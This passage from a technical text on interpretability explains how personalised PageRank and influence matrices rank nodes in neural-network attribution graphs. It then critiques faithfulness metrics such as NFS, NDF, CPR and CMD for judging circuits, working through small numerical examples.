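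Alternatively, one can multiply the shares along each route from a node to the output and add up the products. A node then gets credit for many weak routes as well as for one strong one, and a strong edge into an unimportant node counts for little. Matrix methods from the analysis of web links compute this sum without listing the routes, whose number grows exponentially with depth.

### Personalised PageRank

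PageRank is the algorithm that Google introduced to rank web pages by the links between them. It gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Personalised PageRank asks the same question from a particular starting point, so that the scores describe how important each page is relative to that point. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation*, define it as the solution of

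$$\pi = (1 - \alpha) P \pi + \alpha s$$

Here $\pi$ holds a score for every node, and $s$ specifies where to start. If there is a single starting node, $s$ is 1 for that node and 0 everywhere else. Each column of the matrix $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from one node to each of the others. On the web these are usually equal for all the links on a page, but in a weighted graph they can be proportional to the edge weights. The restart probability $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

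The equation describes a random walk. A walker begins at the starting node and, at each step, returns there with probability $\alpha$ or otherwise follows a random edge out of the current node. A node's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run. Yang and colleagues also give a version in which the walk ends with probability $\alpha$ instead of restarting. The probability that this walk ends at a given node equals that node's score in the first version.

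The version with an ending makes it easier to see what the restart probability does. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a walk takes fewer than six steps on average before it ends, so distant nodes get low scores. A smaller $\alpha$ lets walks go further. Written as a sum over walks of every length, the score is

$$\pi = \alpha \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (1 - \alpha)^{\ell} P^{\ell} s$$

The term $P^{\ell} s$ gives the probability of being at each node after $\ell$ steps if the walk has not ended, and $(1-\alpha)^{\ell}$ is the probability that it has not ended by then.

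The walk can also start from a mixture of nodes. Roth and Liebig (2022), in *Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network*, write the equation in this general form, with a personalisation vector that sets the probability of restarting at each node. The resulting scores are the weighted average of the scores from starting at each node separately. The choice of vector matters for a neural network because restarting from the most active nodes, rather than from the output, gives scores that no longer measure importance to the output.

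Some nodes may be dead ends, with no outgoing edges, so the walk cannot continue from them. Yang and colleagues list several fixes, such as adding an edge from the dead end to itself or to every node. In a neural network, a walk that moves in one direction always reaches a dead end at the inputs or the output.

### Summit

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) used personalised PageRank to extract subgraphs from InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The nodes of its graph are the few thousand channels that make up nine of the network's layers. Each channel applies one learned filter everywhere in the image and produces a map of how strongly the filter responded at each location.

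Summit explains how a network recognises a class of images rather than a single image. For the tench, a kind of fish, it processes all the tench images in ImageNet and builds one graph for them. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph, a name that Ameisen and colleagues later gave to a graph of features for one prompt.

Summit first counts how often each channel is among the most active in its layer. For each tench image, it takes the largest value in each channel's map as that channel's activation. Within each layer, it then selects channels, starting with the most active, until they account for 3% of the layer's total activation. A channel's count is the number of tench images for which it was selected.

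Summit then counts connections. A channel's map is the sum of the filtered maps from the channels in the previous layer. For each image and each channel, Summit finds the largest value in each filtered map and adds one to the counts of the five connections with the highest values. The weight of a connection's edge is the number of images for which it was in the top five. Because the ranking uses the largest value rather than the largest magnitude, a connection that mainly suppresses the next channel will rarely be counted.

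Summit runs personalised PageRank on the two sets of counts. The edge counts determine where the random walk goes, and the activation counts are the personalisation vector, so the walk restarts more often at channels that are frequently active. Before this, Summit divides each layer's activation counts by that layer's highest count to scale them between 0 and 1. Hohman and colleagues say this is necessary because the layers have different numbers of possible connections. The first and last layers have only one neighbouring layer each, so their scores would otherwise be too low.

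They run the algorithm for 100 iterations using the NetworkX library, which takes about 30 seconds per class. They don't give the restart probability, but the documented default damping value for NetworkX's *pagerank* is 0.85, which means restarting with probability 0.15. They then rank the channels in each layer by PageRank score and keep the top ones until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. A few channels have most of the weight, so the resulting graph is small enough for a person to look at. Because the cutoff is applied to each layer separately, every layer stays in the graph, even if it did little for the class.

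The graph for tench surprisingly had channels for fingers, hands and people in the early layers, while channels for fish and scales appeared only in the middle of the network. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training images and found that most show a person holding up the fish. The graph for lionfish, venomous fish that people don't normally hold, contained no channels for people.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by ablation, which would mean disabling the hand channels and seeing whether the network still recognised a tench. The paper instead presents a series of examples in which someone explores the graphs and finds something interesting. The tench example shows that hand channels are active on tench images, as they would be in any network that detects hands, but not that the network uses them to decide on "tench".

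The method can't settle this, because the walk restarts at active channels throughout the network rather than at the output, and the graph has no node for the class. A channel gets a high score if it is often active on the class's images and has strong connections to other such channels. The score is the same whether the channel supports the class, opposes it or has no effect on it.

Hohman and colleagues had a related problem. Five channels, including one that responded to the image border, had high activations on every class. They excluded these channels by hand and recomputed all the graphs. Subtracting each channel's average activation, as NNSlicer does, would probably have dealt with them automatically. Ferrando and Voita's generic heads are the same kind of problem, since a method that measures activity without a contrast also picks up components that are always active.

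Hohman and colleagues point out that Summit also works on one image in principle. However, Summit normally weights edges by counting over many images. With one image, every count would be 0 or 1, so all the edges in the graph would have equal weight and the graph wouldn't show which connections were most influential.

### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues scored importance in graphs of learned features. Each edge in these graphs has a weight for how much its source added to or subtracted from its target on one prompt. (A later section explains how they compute these weights.) Their method works back from the output and combines all the routes to it.

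Let $W_{i \to j}$ be the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. The method takes absolute values and divides by the total weight coming into $j$:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{|W_{i \to j}|}{\sum_k |W_{k \to j}|}$$

So $A_{ji}$ is the share of $j$'s incoming weight that comes from $i$, and the shares for each node with incoming edges add up to 1. Nodes with no incoming edges have only zeros in their rows of the matrix. These include the token embeddings and the error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

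Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the shares that travel along two edges. The entry of $A^2$ for $j$ and $i$ is $\sum_k A_{jk} A_{ki}$, which adds up all the routes from $i$ to $j$ through one intermediate node $k$. Similarly, $A^3$ covers routes with three edges. The total over routes of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The influence of node $i$ on an output $y$ is the entry $B_{yi}$. Reading along the row for $y$ gives the influence of every node in the graph. If there are several candidate outputs, the method takes a weighted average of their rows, using the probability that the model gave to each one. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output weights on the wrong side for this layout of the matrix. As printed, it would look for routes that leave the outputs, and there are none.)

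This is closely related to personalised PageRank. The following derivation is the present author's own and does not come from Ameisen and colleagues.

Imagine a walker who starts at $y$ and moves backwards along the edges, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. The probability of moving from $j$ to $i$ is $A_{ji}$, so the transition matrix $P$ is the transpose $A^\top$. Putting this into the sum over walks, with a starting vector $e_y$ that is 1 at the output and 0 elsewhere, and dividing both sides by $\alpha$ gives

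$$\frac{\pi}{\alpha} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (1 - \alpha)^{\ell} (A^\top)^{\ell} e_y$$

Now let the restart probability go to zero. The factors $(1-\alpha)^{\ell}$ become 1, and the right-hand side becomes

$$e_y + A^\top e_y + (A^\top)^2 e_y + \dots = e_y + B^\top e_y$$

The vector $B^\top e_y$ is the output row of $B$, written as a column. So apart from the 1 in the output's own score, influence is personalised PageRank without the scaling factor $\alpha$, computed backwards from the output with a restart probability of zero.

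This sum is finite because the graph has no cycles, whereas on the web it would be infinite because a walk that never ends keeps visiting pages. Every edge here runs from an earlier point in the computation to a later one, so a backward walk must reach a node with no incoming edges after a limited number of steps, and all later terms are zero. The walk is supposed to end at such a node, so dead ends need no repair.

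A walk without cycles can visit each node at most once, so the influence of a node is the probability that a backward walk from the output passes through it.

### A small graph

Take a graph with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, two features, $f$ and $g$, an error node $e$ and an output $y$. The edges have the following weights:

- $a \to f$: 3, and $b \to f$: −1
- $a \to g$: 1, and $b \to g$: 1
- $f \to y$: 4, $g \to y$: −2, and $e \to y$: 2

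The output is $4 - 2 + 2 = 4$. The absolute values of the weights into $y$ add up to 8, so the shares are 0.5 for $f$ and 0.25 each for $g$ and $e$. These are also their influences, since each has only one route to the output.

The weights into $f$ add up to 4 in absolute terms, of which $a$ has three quarters and $b$ one quarter. The inputs to $g$ are equal, so $a$ and $b$ have half each. The influence of $a$ is then

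$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5$$

and the influence of $b$ is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

With a restart probability of 0.15, each step multiplies the sum by 0.85. Nodes one step from the output lose 15% of their score, and nodes two steps away lose about 28%. The table gives the walk sums before scaling by $\alpha$.

| Node | Steps from the output | Influence (no restart) | Restart probability 0.15 |
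|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| $g$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.213 |
| $e$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.213 |
| $a$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.361 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0.25 | 0.181 |

$f$ and $a$ are tied without restarts, but restarts put $f$ ahead only because it is closer to the output. The effect is small here, but a node ten steps back would keep just 20% of its score. Favoring nearby nodes makes sense on the web, because a page ten links away probably has little to do with the starting page. In a neural network, however, the early steps may be essential to the answer, and a restart probability of zero treats them the same as later ones.

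The influences in the table add up to 1.75, not 1, because the total is the average number of steps in a walk. A walk that goes to $e$ ends after one step, while the others take two steps and pass through two nodes. The total is larger for deeper graphs, so an influence of 0.5 does not mean half of a fixed total shared among all the nodes.

### The cost of dropping signs

The influence of $g$ is 0.25, even though $g$ pushed the output down. Similarly, the influence of $b$ includes its effect on $f$, even though $b$ reduced $f$. Influence measures how much a node was involved, regardless of direction.

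This can be badly misleading when large contributions cancel. If we add two more nodes to the small graph, $p$ and $q$, with edges of +8 and −8 into $y$, the output is still 4. The absolute values of the weights into $y$ now add up to 24, and $p$ and $q$ account for 16 of that. Together they get two thirds of the influence on $y$, and the influence of $f$ falls from 0.5 to 0.17, even though removing both $p$ and $q$ would leave the output unchanged.

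The high scores are partly right, because each of the two nodes matters a lot as long as the other is there. Removing only one would change the output to −4 or 12. But a score for one node can't show what happens when several are removed at once. The previous section described the same problem for edges that work together.

Tracing the signed contributions in the original graph back to the nodes with no inputs would avoid this particular mistake. The feature $f$ has a value of $3 - 1 = 2$ and adds 4 to the output, so each unit flowing into it adds 2. The feature $g$ has a value of $1 + 1 = 2$ and subtracts 2 from the output, so each unit flowing into it subtracts 1. Therefore $a$ contributes $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$, $b$ contributes $-1 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = -3$, and $e$ contributes 2. These add up to the output, 4. The gradient methods of the previous section would give the same numbers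 with zero as the replacement value, because a gradient also adds up all the routes with their signs.

But signed sums can cancel. If a node has one route that adds 5 to the output and another that subtracts 5, its total is zero, and a pruning method would remove the node and both routes. Dividing by signed totals is also unstable. A node with inputs of 8 and −7.9 has a total of 0.1, so its inputs would have shares of 80 and −79. And negative shares are not probabilities, so the random-walk interpretation no longer applies. Absolute values are arguably safer for pruning. They may keep a cancelling pair that the reader doesn't need, but they won't remove a node just because its effects cancel.

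Applied to the plain numbers in this example, Ferrando and Voita's proximity measure instead gives both 8 and −8 an importance of zero, because 8 is as far from the output of 4 as zero is, and −8 is even further. It also gives $g$ zero, even though $g$ reduced the output and was not part of any cancelling pair. The result also depends on the size of the pair. If the pair were +6 and −6, the positive one would get a quarter of the importance and the negative one would get none.

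### From influence to a smaller graph

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges. They sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. In the small graph, the total is 1.75. Nodes $f$ and $a$ together have 57% of it, and $g$, $e$ and $b$ have 14% each. Keeping one of these three brings the share to 71%, and keeping two brings it to 86%. The pseudocode stops before it exceeds the threshold, so it would keep only one of them, and which one depends on how the sort breaks ties.

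Suppose the method keeps $e$. It then recalculates the influences for the smaller graph. The only weights into $y$ are now 4 and 2, so $f$ has a share of two thirds. Since $b$ is gone, all of the weight into $f$ comes from $a$. The influence of $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.67 only because other nodes were removed.

Such shifts are a general problem with cutting pieces out of a graph. *Preserving Personalized Pagerank in Subgraphs* (Vattani, Chakrabarti and Gurevich, 2011) shows that the usual ways of sampling a subgraph do not preserve personalised PageRank values, and proposes algorithms that choose the subgraph's edges to preserve them better. A node's influence in a pruned graph may therefore differ considerably from its influence in the full graph.

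Next come the edges. The score of an edge is its share of the target's incoming weight, multiplied by the influence of the target:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = A_{ji} \times \text{influence}(j)$$

For an output, the method uses the model's probability for that output in place of the influence. Multiplying gives an edge into an unimportant node a low score even if the edge supplies most of that node's input, which corrects the main fault of applying a cut-off at every step. The method then adds edges from the highest score down until they account for about 98% of the total. In the small graph, it keeps all three remaining edges.

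The pruned graph has contributions of 4 and 2 going into an output of 4. Pruning removed $g$, which contributed −2, so a reader would see only the nodes that supported the answer. A different tie-break would have kept $g$ and removed $e$.

Real graphs are much larger, and ties matter less. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the two steps typically reduce the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Most edges evidently have tiny scores, so even a 98% threshold removes many of them. Removing nine nodes in ten also removes most of the edges before the edge threshold applies.

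The 80% is a share of total influence, which counts every node a walk passes through, so it is only loosely related to the share of the output that the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary. They chose them by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important routes and keeping the graph small enough to read. The same values have since become the defaults in circuit-tracer, an open-source library for finding circuits of features that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues introduced in *Circuit-Tracer*. According to the package's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library by default starts the walk from the most probable outputs until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten.

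For long prompts, even building the full graph takes a lot of computation, so Ameisen and colleagues also use influence to decide which parts to build. They begin at the outputs, find the edges into them, and estimate which of the newly found nodes have the most influence. They then find the edges into those nodes, update the estimates, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. The method treats unexplored nodes as error nodes, so a backward walk ends at them. Like NNSlicer and information flow routes, it decides where to search as it goes along, but it chooses the next node by its estimated influence on the output, so it won't follow a strong connection to an unimportant node very far.

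## Measuring whether the subgraph reproduces the answer

A ranking of edges or a pruned graph doesn't guarantee that the surviving connections produce the answer together. The usual check is to run the subgraph alone, with values from the corrupted query on all the cut edges. The experimenter then applies the metric $L$ that was used to score the edges and compares three numbers:

- $L(M(q))$, for the full model on the original query
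- $L(M(q'))$, for the full model on the corrupted query
- $L(C(q))$, for the subgraph $C$ on the original query

Suppose the full model gives "Amy" a logit 3.0 higher than "Laura" in the snack sentence and gives the two names equal logits in the corrupted version. A subgraph with a gap of 2.7 in the snack sentence reproduces most of the difference, and one with a gap of 0.3 has lost nearly all of it. This comparison covers only the output, and a later section covers whether the steps also match.

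### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A researcher might want more from a subgraph than closeness to the model's output. A subgraph is *sufficient* if it gives the model's output when everything else is ablated. It is *necessary* if ablating only the subgraph stops the model from giving that output. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its edges changes what it produces.

A small example shows how these can differ. A network has two attention heads, A and B, each able to copy the right name to the output. Edge 1 runs from the embedding to A, and edge 2 runs from A to the logits. Edges 3 and 4 do the same for B. Each head works only if both of its edges are intact. The output is 1 if one or both heads work, and 0 if neither does.

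| Subgraph | Output alone | Output of the rest | Sufficient | Necessary | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Edges 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Edges 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| All four | 1 | – | yes | yes | no |

No subgraph of this network meets all three conditions. A sufficient subgraph must contain a complete route, say edges 1 and 2. To be necessary as well, it must include edge 3 or edge 4, because otherwise head B would still supply the answer after the subgraph was removed. But that extra edge is idle, since edges 1 and 2 already give the full output. If the subgraph includes all four edges, each one looks idle when removed alone. GPT-2's name movers and their backups are a similar case in a real network.

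So researchers have to decide which property matters most, and for single queries they have mainly chosen sufficiency. Wu and Barez also test necessity by running only the edges outside each query circuit (its complement).

### The normalised faithfulness score

Raw values of $L$ are hard to compare across queries, because a gap of 0.5 is large for one question and small for another. The normalised faithfulness score (NFS) puts them on a common scale:

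$$\text{NFS}(C) = \frac{L(C(q)) - L(M(q'))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}$$

A score of 1 means the subgraph matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted query. The subgraph that reached 2.7 in the snack sentence scores 0.9. For a capability circuit, the same formula uses averages of $L$ over a dataset.

The formula does not keep the score between 0 and 1. Wu and Barez illustrate this with three marketing questions from MMLU, using the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Here $L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three incorrect ones. The scores in the last column are recomputed from the rounded values in the table.

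| | Edges kept | Full model | Corrupted query | Subgraph | Reported NFS | Recomputed NFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Query 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Query 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | −1.53 |

For query 1, the calculation is $(0.10 + 0.16)/(-0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26/0.12 \approx 2.17$. The results differ slightly from the reported scores because of rounding. Each input can be off by up to 0.005, and dividing by a small gap magnifies the error, so the exact score for query 1 could be between about 2.00 and 2.36. All three reported scores fall within the range that rounding allows.

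The score goes wrong on each query for a different reason. On query 1, the full model favours the correct option slightly less than the average incorrect one, and corrupting the query lowers its result by only another 0.12. Dividing by 0.12 turns a modest difference into a score above 2. The subgraph favours an option that the full model did not, even though the score suggests that it reproduces the model's behaviour twice over.

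On query 2, the model does better when the question is replaced with a bare request for the most likely option, which raises $L$ from 0.17 to 0.39. The denominator is therefore negative, so the subgraph scores above 1 because it favours the correct option less than the full model does.

On query 3, the model is confident and the gap is reasonably large. But the model also favours the correct option on the corrupted query, possibly because of that option's position in the list, so zero on the NFS scale corresponds to an $L$ of 0.53. The subgraph's $L$ is well below that, so its score is negative.

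Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily make the score stable. The mean NFS over all 152 astronomy questions still swung widely as Wu and Barez enlarged the subgraphs, although it mostly stayed between 0 and 1 for indirect-object sentences. Circuits can score badly on indirect-object sentences too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits that EAP chose, with 5% of GPT-2's edges, had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40 when tested on the type of sentence they came from. The lowest score was for sentences with three people.

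### Normalized Deviation Faithfulness

Wu and Barez propose a different score for single queries, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). It measures how far the subgraph is from the full model in either direction:

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The fraction inside the absolute value equals $1 - \text{NFS}$, so NDF depends only on how far NFS, the older score, is from 1. If NFS is between 0 and 1, the two scores are equal. An NFS of 1.2 becomes an NDF of 0.8, because overshooting by a fifth of the gap counts the same as falling short by a fifth. Any NFS below 0 or above 2 becomes an NDF of 0.

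The three marketing questions get NDF scores of 0.00, 0.68 and 0.00. With the rounded inputs, the second score is 0.64 and the other two are still zero. These scores are easier to average than 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57, but some of their stability comes from discarding information, since 2.15 and −1.57 both become zero.

The subgraph for query 1 differs from the full model by 0.14, and the one for query 3 by 1.09, nearly eight times as much, but both score 0 because the score is cut off at zero. The subgraph for query 2 differs by 0.08 and scores 0.68. The scores for queries 1 and 2 differ mostly because their denominators are 0.12 and 0.22, not because of how closely the subgraphs follow the model.

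The denominator depends on the corrupted query. If another corruption had lowered $L$ to −0.44 on query 1, the gap would have been 0.40, and the same subgraph output would have scored 0.65 instead of 0. In practice, the subgraph's output would change too, because the cut edges carry values from the corrupted run. An NDF score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researcher removed from the query.

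An average NDF doesn't measure the share of answers that the subgraphs recover. Ten subgraphs that score 0.6 each, which is about Wu and Barez's average on MMLU, have the same average as six that score 1 and four that score 0. An individual score also doesn't show whether the favored answer stayed the same. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 0.2 between two options, and the corrupted query gives −1.8. A subgraph at −0.2 scores 0.8 even though it favors the other option. If the full model is instead at 2 and the corrupted query at 1, a subgraph at 4 scores 0 even though it favors the same option more strongly. It would be useful to also report how often the subgraph and the full model choose the same option.

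That average should be compared with the score of randomly chosen subgraphs, which is around 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice questions rather than zero. Wu and Barez explain that some random subgraphs land within one gap of the full model by chance, since the options alone influence the answer. NDF can't be negative, so the subgraphs that miss badly don't offset the ones that come close.

The complements of the query circuits score about the same as random subgraphs, which Wu and Barez take as evidence that the circuits are necessary. However, the complements score low for every method of choosing the circuit, including methods that produce unfaithful circuits, so the test does little to separate good circuits from bad ones. A complement that overshot the full model by a wide margin would also score zero, as if removing the circuit had destroyed the preference.

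There is some evidence that circuits with higher scores are more useful. Wu and Barez took 50 prompts on which GPT-2 Small strongly prefers the stereotypical gender, such as "he" after a sentence about a doctor. They built ten circuits for each prompt and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. Then they used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and worst circuits, and set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The effects on probability were small. The initial bias was 0.54, and zeroing the features from the best circuits reduced it by only 0.06.

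### Scores over many sizes

NFS and NDF each describe a subgraph of one size. To compare methods, the MIB benchmark looks at how faithfulness changes as the subgraph grows. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of the subgraph that a method selects when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges. Mueller and colleagues define the benchmark's two measures as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

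and approximate both from a few sizes. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, which is where a subgraph matches the model.

Suppose two methods are each scored at four equally spaced subgraph sizes. One method's subgraphs score 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.0, and the other's score 0.9 each time. Both methods have a CPR of 0.9, but the first has a CMD of $(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.4$ and the second has a CMD of 0.1. If no subgraph scores above 1, CPR and CMD add up to 1, so either one determines the other. When subgraphs do score above 1, the two measures can differ greatly, as with the leading CPR of 5.6 in September 2026.

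Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the components that help a model do well, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. CMD is the better fit for explaining one answer, since the answer may be wrong. Wu and Barez derived NDF from CMD, and it serves the same purpose.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) rejects CMD because it penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer. Suppose an output of 4 is the sum of contributions of 3, 3, 2 and −4. A method that ranks components by absolute size selects the −4 first, and the resulting subgraph has a faithfulness of −1, even though that component belongs in any full account of how the model reached 4. The objection is reasonable for small subgraphs, but CPR has the opposite fault of rewarding methods that leave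 the −4 out for as long as possible.

MIB measures the size of every subgraph in edges so that different kinds can be compared. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron counts as that number divided by the width of the residual stream. But almost all of a method's score depends on subgraphs too large for anyone to read. Subgraphs with less than 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the range the score is integrated over, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1% is about 16,000 edges.

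### How much the ablation matters

All these scores assume a particular way of silencing the rest of the model, and there are many to choose from. Miller and colleagues list six decisions:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to damage an original run or repair a corrupted one
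- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main test case is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% under one combination of choices. This is surprising because the node test is more lenient in one respect, since it leaves every connection between two circuit nodes intact, including connections that are not in the circuit. Presumably some of these extra connections work against the answer. Using replacement values from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages.

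Neither replacement value is reliably the stricter test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments on models trained to have mostly zero weights, good scores were much easier to get with values from another prompt than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying to read. Even the circuits found with averages did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a more demanding test that replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the change should not matter.

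The direction of the test can matter even more. An experimenter can corrupt everything outside the subgraph, or start from the corrupted run and restore the original values inside it. These tests are not equivalent because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the subgraph. Using restored values stored from the original run creates a further problem. In the network with heads A and B, restoring only edge 2 to its original value gives an output of 1, because that value already includes A's contribution. Keeping only edge 2 in the usual test gives 0, because A then receives a corrupted input.

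This matters when a study reports a very small circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models that grade other models' text. It starts from a corrupted run, restores the highest-scoring edges, and measures the median share of the grading signal recovered. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the signal. For one task in Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough. Those five edges may well carry the decisive information at a late stage, but this doesn't mean that they could compute it from the prompt while everything else stayed corrupted. The result isn't comparable with Wu and Barez's 5,000 edges.

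Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit. I think they're right, so we can't tell which of two circuits is better by comparing a score of 0.8 from one study with a score of 0.6 from another.

### Tests against chance

Even with the method fixed, it isn't obvious how high a score has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the single number with statistical tests. Three of these ask whether a circuit is ideal:

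- **Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other on about half of the inputs. The circuit fails if the split is too uneven.
- **Independence.** If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the performance of its complement should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. Any remaining dependence means that some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
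- **Minimality.** The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the result changes when they remove an edge from one of these paths. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

Two circuits that researchers had written directly into a model's weights passed all three tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained transformers did. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for choosing a later year failed all three tests. For two of the discovered circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little effect.

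These tests are strict in some ways, but a flawed circuit can still pass them. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much, so a circuit whose scores are far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. Each test also assumes that the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because there were too few examples to reveal its faults.

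Equivalence and independence can't be tested on a single query because they need a distribution of inputs. A more flexible test from the same work checks whether a circuit is more faithful than most random circuits. It can be adapted to a single query, since any number of random circuits can be drawn for that query. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied this test to three capability circuits. Its indirect-object circuit had 0.4% of the model's nodes and was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model.

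Subgraphs found by single-query methods don't always outperform random ones. On astronomy questions, the subgraphs that Wu and Barez built from EAP-IG scores did no better than random ones on average until they contained about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model.

### The circuits that people actually read

The most encouraging faithfulness results often come from circuits larger than those in a paper's diagrams. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers mostly deal with specific words. They report that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the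 model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half.

But for the circuit that they interpreted in detail, they set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about 100 nodes, unless that claim describes an average over the four types of sentence they tested and faithfulness is much lower for this type. The features in the diagram account for about a fifth of the model's performance above the baseline, and the rest depends on nodes that the diagram leaves out.

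The 86 nodes may still have been well chosen. Marks and colleagues also found that ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task. The nodes can therefore be important without being enough to reproduce that performance, like edges 1 and 3 in the network with two heads. We can reasonably conclude that the model uses these features, but not that they make up most of what it does.

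Later work with the same kind of circuit had a similar problem. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that are easy to misread at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill was…". They annotated by hand every feature in two circuits from Pythia-70M. The first had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, and the second had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, which means it produced the model's preference more than three times too strongly. They acknowledge that neither circuit captured the full mechanism. Reaching a faithfulness close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

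So the figure of 0.21 is not an isolated case, although the 3.48 shows that readable circuits can err in either direction. Both studies looked at whole tasks, and a single query might need fewer features. The best single-query results so far come from a model built to have sparse, interpretable neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits of neurons for individual prompts, such as one about a hungry character who "went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat". For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 or more, and the median size was 12. A person can read 12 neurons, but the result applies only to this architecture, not to the models that people already use.

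## Choosing which connections to keep

A faithfulness score measures how good a finished subgraph is, but a researcher first needs a rule for choosing which edges to keep from a list of edge scores. The simplest rules select edges directly from the list without running the model again. Other methods search for a set of components that reproduces the output. These usually get better faithfulness scores, but the resulting subgraph may no longer describe what the original network did.

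### Thresholds, budgets and growth from the output

One rule keeps every edge whose score is above a threshold, so the size of the subgraph varies from query to query. Edge scores are in the units of the metric $L$, so a query with a large logit difference tends to have more edges above a given threshold. Another rule keeps the $N$ edges with the highest scores, which gives every query a subgraph of the same size.

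Neither rule checks whether the edges connect to one another. Suppose the subgraph includes an edge from a head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 5, but none of the edges that leave this MLP. The edge changes what the MLP computes, but no other component receives the result, so the edge counts toward the budget without affecting the subgraph's output.

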